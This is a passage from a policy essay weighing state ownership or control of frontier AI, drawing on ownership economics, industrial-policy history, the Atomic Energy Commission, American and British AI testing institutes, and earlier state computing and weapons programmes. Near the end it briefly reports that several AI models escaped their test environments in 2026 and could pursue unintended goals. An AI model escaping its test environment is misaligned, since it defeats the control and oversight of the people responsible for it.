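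Hart and colleagues also consider self-interested politicians. A corrupt politician tends to privatise too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a valuable contract than a manager will for a job the government can take back. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs tends to keep too much in public hands. Nationalising a lab would therefore make more sense in a country where companies bribe politicians than in one where politicians give jobs to their supporters.

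They favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. They would keep the armed forces public, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could refuse to use them in an emergency until the government paid more. The government can also dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it could not act against a company until the company broke its contract, which might be too late.

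Building a better frontier AI model is like designing a weapon, except that nobody can yet write a reliable specification for safety. Deciding who may use a model that could defeat an army is more like military command. This suggests leaving much of the development to private companies while giving the state control over the most dangerous models, but not ownership of everything a lab does.

### Officials who can steer an industry

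A government can want safety and still be bad at achieving it. Political scientists have looked for the qualities that let some states guide private industry successfully, and their most influential examples come from East Asia.

Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) is a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The ministry was small and recruited some of the country's best graduates through a very hard exam. Private companies owned the factories and competed with each other, but for years the ministry controlled their access to foreign currency and foreign technology. Companies often complied with officials' informal requests. When Sumitomo Metal refused to cut its steel output in 1965, the ministry threatened to restrict its coal imports, and the company gave in.

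The ministry also made mistakes that companies were able to correct. In the early 1960s it wanted to limit the number of carmakers, but Honda, then known for motorcycles, started making cars anyway. Honda could not have done this if a single state company had made all of Japan's cars.

Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) explains that South Korea demanded performance in return for its subsidies. The government controlled the banks and gave cheap credit to companies that met its targets, especially for exports. It could also let a badly run company fail. When the carmaker Shinjin got into trouble in the 1970s, a state bank took over its stake in a joint venture, and the stake later went to Daewoo. Exports were a good test of performance because foreign customers had no reason to please the Korean government.

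This discipline would be hard to copy in a state AI project. The project could report better test scores every year, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was getting safer. If it had absorbed all the domestic labs, there would also be no domestic rival to take over when it failed, as Daewoo did when other Korean firms failed. Even in Korea the discipline didn't last. Daewoo borrowed far too much and collapsed in 1999.

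*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, argues that public managers have weak incentives because governments are more willing to cover their losses. Hart and colleagues had instead assumed that public managers were easier to replace. If the reply is right, replacing the head of a failing state lab wouldn't be enough. Congress would have to be willing to refuse the lab more money, which is difficult once politicians have described the project as essential to national survival.

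*Embedded Autonomy* (1995), by Peter Evans, compares the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea. Evans argues that officials must be close enough to companies to know what is technically possible, but also need secure careers and professional standards of their own, or the companies will end up steering them. He found that governments generally did better by helping private computer firms grow than by making computers themselves. He also warns that success undermines the arrangement, because companies that have grown strong with the state's help no longer need it. American AI labs are already strong enough not to need that help.

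Some economists doubt that the officials deserve much credit. Richard Beason and David Weinstein found in 1996 that Japan had given a disproportionate share of its support to slow-growing industries, with no sign that it had raised productivity. The work of Johnson, Amsden and Evans is therefore more useful for describing capable officials than for proving that they make an industry grow. None of the three was studying safety, and an official can know an industry well and push it effectively towards a target without ever asking whether the product is dangerous.

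### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once made a single agency responsible for both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the country's nuclear weapons complex from the Manhattan Project in 1947. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to encourage the new industry as well as license its reactors.

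The two jobs conflicted. In the mid-1960s the commission shelved an update of its main accident study, whose draft estimated that the worst accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The public didn't see the papers until 1973. By then reactors had become much larger, and their safety depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water if normal cooling failed. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the start of 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the mock core. Meanwhile, the commission was putting much of its research money into breeder reactors, a new type it was keen to build. At public hearings that opened in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its rules for emergency cooling.

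Congress had a special committee to oversee the commission, but the committee was one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. In 1974 Congress split the commission. Licensing and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Research and weapons production went to a new agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The split didn't change attitudes immediately, because the regulator inherited its staff from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived. By 1987 the regulator was strict enough to shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Its critics think it became too strict, since an agency with no stake in nuclear power's success has little reason to approve reactors quickly. High building costs and weak demand for electricity also held the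 industry back, so it is hard to know how much the regulator slowed it.

Congress also gave the new regulator no authority over the government's own weapons plants. The Energy Department continued to supervise them itself, and in June 1989 FBI agents raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. A state AI project would resemble Rocky Flats more than Peach Bottom, because the government would own the site and want its product. Separating promotion from regulation would do little good if the regulator had no authority over the project.

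### Seven conditions

Together, the economics and the history suggest that a state should meet these conditions before it directs frontier AI:

1. **A fixed aim.** The law puts safety ahead of speed, so the aim doesn't depend on who is president.
2. **Skill.** Officials know enough to judge the research, and the state pays enough to keep them.
3. **Access without dependence.** Officials see unreleased models and talk to the people who build them, but don't rely on labs for money or tests.
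4. **Separation.** The body that checks safety doesn't promote the industry, buy its models or run the project.
5. **Power to stop.** That body can halt training or release, including inside a state project.
6. **An end to support.** The government sets goals that a project can visibly miss, and stops paying if it does.
7. **Publication.** The checkers publish what they find, apart from details that would help an attacker.

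The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would meet the fifth condition and much of the fourth. The second and third conditions are hard to meet together, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab or hope to.

Nearly all of these conditions would be just as useful for regulating private labs, so a government that already has them can do a good deal about safety without buying a company. Buying one won't create these conditions where they are missing. A government may still want ownership for other reasons, such as sharing the profits or controlling military use.

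### American and British testers

CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the obvious place to look for these abilities in the United States. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff |
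| Access to unreleased models | Labs volunteer it | Labs volunteer it |
| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Place in government | Part of the Commerce Department | Part of a ministry |

#### Money and skill

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget almost six times as large as CAISI's, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which includes half of a two-year $10 million loan in CAISI's budget. Without the loan, the ratio is about eight to one, as in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The gap is likely to grow. The British government promised its institute another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also gets priority access to public computing.

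Both budgets are tiny compared with the labs'. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISI's yearly budget on computing in less than four hours, and the equivalent of the British institute's in less than a day. The administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, as NIST's *Careers at CAISI* notes, so its yearly budget comes to less than $1 million for each. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that this isn't enough to keep the government ready for new developments in AI. Even the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026).

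CAISI has respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But according to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have passed on some findings privately. Even so, it will struggle to catch up without new staff, and at the end of September all six of its teams were closed to applicants. The extra posts that the White House wants for 2027 would help if Congress pays for them and CAISI, which can hire only US citizens, can fill them.

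Judging American capacity by CAISI alone would be unfair, because the NSA also tests top models, though it does so in secret.

#### Closeness to the labs

The British institute is closest to what Evans had in mind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with this experience know what to ask a lab, but they may also share its assumptions.

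Money from the labs is a more obvious risk. Britain plans to put £100 million into a new AI laboratory for biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support the work with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but a government that relies on them might still hesitate to confront either company. The risk is somewhat smaller because the credits don't go to the institute that tests the models.

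CAISI has a similar problem with its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, all with both harmless and dangerous uses, that CAISI developed with the data company Scale AI. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised the danger. The test is useful, and its developers keep the questions secret so that labs can't train their models on them. But Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the secrecy depends on Scale not sharing the questions with Meta.

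Labs can also lose interest in being tested, or governments can block the testing. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website the same month without explanation. The British institute is better funded but faced a bigger obstacle, because another country can cut off its access to models. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from the newest models, and that the institute had resumed its work by October. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) notes that the new tests followed work with the labs and the US government.

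#### Promoters as regulators

The American government is repeating the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake on a small scale. CAISI is supposed to find dangerous capabilities in American models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also tasks it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An honest report that a leading American model was unsafe would make both tasks harder.

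The same mixture exists higher up in government. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law against the same companies, and the Pentagon's technology chief, whose department is one of their customers.

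Britain also mixes the two aims. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee meant both to realise AI's opportunities and to manage it safely, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Someone at the top of a government has to weigh safety against growth, so combining the aims there is less worrying than combining them inside the agency that does the testing. If that agency also has to promote growth, ministers may never learn what they are giving up.

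#### Power and publication

Neither tester can stop a model. The US government did stop two in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, but CAISI had little to do with the decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No US law requires the officials who can block a model to listen to those who test it.

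Burnham has asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but they can refuse. His government is planning to change the law on reporting AI incidents, but the changes wouldn't give the institute a veto.

The two countries differ most on publication. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports of the ban (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI's website still features its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so the public may learn more from CAISI about a Chinese model than about the American models that officials held back.

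On November 30, by contrast, the British institute published a letter to Burnham at his request. The letter warned of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It supported a campaign Burnham was already running. The institute's independence will face a harder test when it finds something a prime minister would rather keep quiet.

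CAISI has already failed a test of that kind. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of its parent agency is temporarily running it. Officials have also asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, and the British institute benefits from its link to the prime minister. But such access helps only if staff can deliver bad news without losing their jobs.

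#### What Congress could change

Neither country runs a state project, so nobody knows whether either would stop funding one that failed. Congress could address the other gaps. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's role into law and authorise up to $20 million a year for it. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a standalone agency within the department. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, which is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a day.

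Some members of the House have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience handling secrets, but it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon is one of the labs' customers. An agency outside all three would fit the history best, but it would have no cabinet secretary to defend its budget. Congress would therefore need to give it funding that a president or an angry committee couldn't easily cut.

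## Whether past state programmes are a guide to AI

Debates about a state AI project usually rely on analogies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of others, and notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work, researchers often use the analogy for purposes that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. But a government that copies the Manhattan Project needs the reasons for that project's success to apply to AI as well.

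Two less famous programmes are closer in subject because they tried to build AI. Japan ran the Fifth Generation computer project, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | Landing people on the moon and bringing them back | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Machines that see, speak and reason |
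| Customer | The US military | NASA | No definite buyer | The US armed forces, then industry |
| State expertise at the start | Little | Considerable | Some, though companies supplied most of the engineers | Considerable |
| Rival | Germany | Soviet Union | American computer companies | Japan and the Soviet Union |
| Duration | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1982–93 | 1983–93 |
| Outcome | Two bombs dropped on Japan | Six landings | Working prototypes that industry didn't want | No machine intelligence, but some useful parts |

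### The bomb and the moon

In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared the first two, both successes, with the energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. The energy programmes cost more in total than either project but achieved less. In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, officials responded to a foreign threat by setting one concrete goal, and the government was the only customer. The energy programmes had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and their results had to appeal to private buyers.

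When the Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, nobody knew which fuel would work, so the Army built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. The project ended up costing about 15 times the first estimate, though that estimate covered a shorter period. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department whatever money it asked for, though they knew almost nothing about the project.

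Apollo was public from the start. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. At the peak, contractors employed about nine out of ten people working on NASA's programmes.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent three years planning its project, in well over a hundred meetings. It chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The target was a machine with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences (steps of if-then reasoning) a second. The research institute, ICOT, was given ten years, later extended to eleven.

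The institute built its own special computers, its own programming language and an operating system to match. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays the organisers' account, including a forecast for the year 2000. By then a large cabinet would hold at least 500 processors, ten to a board, and each board would make 20 million inferences a second:

50 boards × 20 million = 1 billion.

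The organisers expected to reach the top of their target range about seven years after the project ended. Most of the software ran only on the institute's own machines, so the ministry paid for two more years of work to make it run on ordinary ones.

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and hadn't produced technology that Japanese industry wanted. Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The plan had looked sensible in 1982, but the computer industry went in another direction, and Japan's patience became a weakness. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

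Technical evaluators judged Japan's Fifth Generation project more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software, and the large gains from running many processors at once. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the shared plan the most valuable part because it gathered the best available advice from around the world and gave it to Japanese companies.

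Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, conceded that critics could call it naive to try to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. He thought the larger benefit was in people, because ICOT introduced company engineers to email, university researchers and each other, and produced an unusual number of PhDs. Tick had spent a year there on a grant, which gave him a close view but probably also some sympathy for the project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the staff at about 100 young engineers, so most of any wider effect must have come through the companies and universities that worked with them.

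Economists disagreed about whether the project succeeded. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that it met its main objective, basic research for the international community, and had never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. The planning record partly supports them, since the ministry was discussing a shift from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to science. But the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals". In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) found that the project spread knowledge well but doubted that it could be a model for later ones. That seems the fairest verdict. Training engineers is worth funding, but it is not enough for a state that wants to build AGI before its rivals.

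### America's Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993, partly because the Japanese project had alarmed Congress. It later commissioned a history of the effort but withdrew its support before the book was finished. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is more critical than an official history would probably have been.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would allow better computers, which would run better AI software, which would produce machine intelligence. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led. His boss, Robert Cooper, needed products with delivery dates to persuade Congress and the armed forces, so the plan promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles.

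The two approaches never fitted together. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and over the decade DARPA tried at least eight management schemes. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts didn't connect. Nobody produced a general-purpose expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to new problems, and the vision software couldn't reliably interpret camera images. Carnegie Mellon University's third self-driving vehicle used a laptop that the programme hadn't developed.

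Some parts of the initiative did well. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and DARPA helped prove that computers with very large numbers of processors could work. A logistics program was reportedly useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative had spent on AI. But DARPA gradually replaced the goal of machine intelligence with raw computing speed. The initiative ended in June 1993, and Congress never asked what had happened to the original goal.

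*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. This is a good defence of both computing projects. Strategic Computing hoped for machines that carried out 10 billion instructions a second. One Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, or 100,000 times as many. The two kinds of operation aren't equivalent, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Private companies couldn't build intelligent machines in the 1980s either, so the projects' failures don't show that a government couldn't do it now.

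Past state programmes are useful mainly as evidence of how officials cope when a plan goes wrong. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to a fixed technical path while the industry moved on to other approaches, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative changed course so often that it never integrated its components. Today's labs know far more about how to build AI than anyone did in 1982, but a government would still have to avoid both mistakes.

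### Five doubts about the comparison

#### No finish line

The explosion of the first atomic bomb in July 1945 showed clearly that it worked. AGI has no comparable test, and even the commission that proposed a race to build it used two different standards for what counts as AGI. The first country to build AGI would also need to keep improving its models, because a rival might be only months behind.

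A defender of a state project could reply that the goals of the Manhattan Project and Apollo weren't as final as they look. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and it and the United States went on building more powerful ones for decades. The moon landing was one part of a much wider contest in space, and President Kennedy chose it partly because the United States had a good chance of getting there first. A government could set an equally definite goal for AI, such as building a data centre that the best foreign hackers can't break into.

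A definite target helps only if the government keeps it. When DARPA's target of a self-driving vehicle proved too hard, its computing office turned to building a machine that could do a trillion operations a second. That was easier to measure, and engineers eventually did it, but speed does not make a computer intelligent. An AI project that struggled to make its models safe could likewise start reporting their size instead.

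#### A product with a civilian market

Few people outside the government wanted an atomic bomb or a moon rocket, but AI labs sell to the public, and their models are useful in thousands of ordinary jobs. Chessen and Martell therefore think it is dangerous to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would decide a contest between countries just by existing. They expect the country that applies AI most effectively across its economy to gain more than one that only invents it.

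Military importance doesn't require state control of an industry. Aschenbrenner's case for a state project relies on rapid progress, enormous investment and decisive military value. Electricity once had all three, yet governments mostly remained customers. The same is true of steel, explosives and computers, which armies also depend on. Governments can leave the early steps of production open and guard the last few. A B-2 bomber, for example, needs electricity and jet engines, but knowing how to make both isn't enough to build one. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees nearly the whole process.

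If AI is more like electricity, an army can buy a general model and combine it with its own secret data and tools. The government already knows how to protect those, so it doesn't need to move every researcher to a secure site.

This argument was stronger in mid-2024, when models were much less useful without added tools. GPT-4 alone could solve about 2 percent of the real software problems on a standard test, while a product that gave a model extra tools could solve 14 to 23 percent. But OpenAI's Astra may have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking without any army adapting it. For hacking, at least, the trained model may now be close to a finished weapon, and it is much easier to steal than a power station.

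That justifies state protection for the most dangerous models and the large chip clusters that train them, but not taking over the companies that use weaker models to answer customers' questions or schedule deliveries.

#### Expertise in private hands

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the atomic bomb project and AI development polar opposites, because the government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. But officials in 1942 understood the science less well than this suggests. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and most of the Americans who understood it worked at universities. The Army hired them, and it paid the University of California to operate Los Alamos. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under an Army contract, for a profit of one dollar.

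A government can therefore borrow expertise it doesn't have, and it could do the same by hiring a contractor to run an AI laboratory. But the terms would be much worse. DuPont was working for its country in wartime, and physicists who wanted to work on a large reactor had almost nowhere else to go. AI researchers can choose among several rich employers, and much of what they know isn't written down.

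The computing projects add two complications. Odagiri and colleagues found that lending company researchers to a temporary institute worked well in Japan because Japanese researchers seldom changed employers. American AI researchers change jobs often, so the same arrangement would add less. Expertise inside the government also isn't enough to make a programme succeed. DARPA had been funding computer research since 1962, and Kahn was among the best-informed people in the field, but the agency still couldn't make the parts of Strategic Computing work together.

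#### Slow public money

American agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the year it covers. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have grown 32-fold by the time the agencies can spend the money.

The Japanese and DARPA computing projects both had trouble keeping up with technical change that was much slower than in AI today. Japan committed itself to logic programming, and DARPA bought researchers specialised computers for LISP, then the main American language for AI, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations.

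A government can set a programme's budget without committing to a single method. In the Manhattan Project, the US Army backed two bomb fuels because it couldn't tell which would work. At DARPA, Stephen Squires gave small sums to many ideas and larger sums only to those that kept passing tests. Roland and Shiman consider this arguably the most successful of the agency's schemes. It still depended on good judgement by the people in charge. In 1993 government auditors criticised DARPA for neglecting software and favouring two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines, and about a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy.

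Private companies also back the wrong designs, but their rivals may have backed better ones. A single project has to deliberately pursue several approaches, and its managers will be under pressure to drop the ones that look wasteful.

The Manhattan Project got its money quickly because Congress asked so few questions. A president could try to fund an AI project the same way, but that would weaken scrutiny by Congress, the body best placed to stop the project.

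#### A product that may act on its own

Unlike a bomb, which does nothing until someone sets it off, an AI model can pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. In 2026, several models got out of their test environments. A government could own every copy of a model and still not control what the model does. Barnett and Scher list many ways a US national project could fail, any one of which would defeat its purpose, and judge the project "unlikely to succeed at its stated goals".

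This problem is just as serious for a private lab. A state project might handle it better, because it could wait. Barnett and Scher suggest that if such a project decided its plans were too dangerous, it could switch to developing the technology to enforce a halt.

The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect such restraint. Its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, calculated that the risk was negligible and went ahead. They at least had a well-tested theory for this calculation, while nobody has one for how an AI much more capable than people would behave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after Allied intelligence had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

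Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's progress in AI. She wants an AGI project to spend heavily on finding out how close its rivals are, using clues such as how much electricity their data centres use. Good intelligence would help, but the Americans had it by the end of 1944 and still continued the project.

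### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, would object to a state project even if it avoided all these problems. In June 2026 he argued against both "hard" nationalisation, meaning government ownership, and a "soft" kind in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. (Cheng and Katzke use the second term more broadly.)

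Thierer first argues that competition shows which ideas work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing which firms and methods to support would probably have missed them. He also expects that companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform it, concluded that the board protected existing airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

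Third, Thierer thinks the United States leads in technology because it doesn't run its industry as authoritarian states do, so it would lose that advantage by copying them. Finally, he fears for free speech, because a government with a stake in an AI company could influence its models' answers. The Trump administration has already used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and the head of the communications regulator has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage.

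The argument about speech is the strongest of the four, because a chatbot's answers are much easier to manipulate for political purposes than a steel plant's output, and much harder to check. The airline example is weaker evidence against nationalisation, because the board regulated private companies and owned none. Its history counts at least as much against a licensing agency for AI.

His account of American success also leaves out how much the government paid for. DARPA funded the ARPANET, which grew into the internet, and early work on computer graphics. But it did so without owning the computer industry, so this history is a better argument for public research funding than for nationalisation.

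Thierer accepts broad taxes and general regulation. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) takes a similar position in reply to two economists who want to nationalise parts of the industry. Khanna would have the state act as a referee and set up protected settings in which companies can test new tools. For either approach to work against the dangers of frontier AI, the state would need the power to make companies stop, and Thierer is wary of licensing, which is one form of that power.

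### Apollo or the Manhattan Project as the pattern

Chessen and Martell want a large national programme, but think the commission picked the wrong precedent. They prefer Apollo, which was public and civilian and produced technology with both military and commercial value, to the Manhattan Project, which was secret, military and aimed at a single use. They argue that a secret military project would make people distrust AI, as happened with nuclear power, and could provoke a militarised race with China, which the United States should want to avoid. They also doubt that the United States would win such a race easily, because China can build power stations and other infrastructure quickly.

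The proposed Apollo-style programme would help small businesses adopt AI, fund research methods that companies neglect, and pay for work on safety and security. It would also develop civilian uses such as personalised teaching, collect data on how experts solve problems, expand the electricity supply and conduct diplomacy with China.

Most of these are good ideas, but together they don't look much like Apollo, which had one goal and a deadline. The Congressional Research Service contrasted Apollo with energy research, which had to balance security of supply, cost and the environment. A programme with seven aims and no equivalent of the moon landing looks more like energy research. It might still be useful, but its supporters couldn't cite Apollo as evidence that it would succeed.

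The Apollo programme's openness is a better reason to copy it. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. The public learned of it at once, Congress held public hearings, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before flying another crew. If a secret AI project had a comparable accident, officials could decide not to disclose it.

An AI project can't be open about everything, though. NASA could televise a launch without giving away the rocket, but a lab that publishes its model weights gives away the whole model. An Apollo-style AI project could report its test results, accidents and spending while keeping the weights and its most dangerous methods secret.

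Apollo's funding was also unsteady, peaking in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then falling quickly. Keeping AI safe will take money for as long as people use it, and a programme that depends on excitement about a race may lose its budget as soon as someone appears to have won.

### Which doubts apply to any state role

| Doubt | Against a single secret project | Against other state roles |
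|---|---|---|
| No finish line | Strong, because the project exists to win a race | Weak, since testing and research can continue indefinitely |
| Civilian market | Strong, because secrecy cuts the models off from ordinary users | Weak for general rules, or a public lab beside private ones |
| Private expertise | Strong if the state replaces or coerces the labs | Moderate, because testers and regulators need experts too |
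| Slow public money | Strong, because a wrong choice has no domestic rival to correct it | Moderate, because rules and budgets also go out of date |
| AI acting on its own | Strong | None in particular, because private labs have the same problem |

The allied partnership Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would weaken some of the objections to a secret national project. He expects other countries to see it as less threatening. But if it absorbed the private labs as planned, it would still be one organisation making one set of technical bets, so the lessons of the Fifth Generation project would apply to it too.

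Slow government is a problem for regulators too, though usually a smaller one than for state projects. A state project has to keep making better technical choices than every rival to stay at the frontier, while a regulator has to recognise a dangerous model and be able to stop it. A regulator can do this with somewhat outdated knowledge, as long as it can see the model before release and put the burden of proof on the developer.
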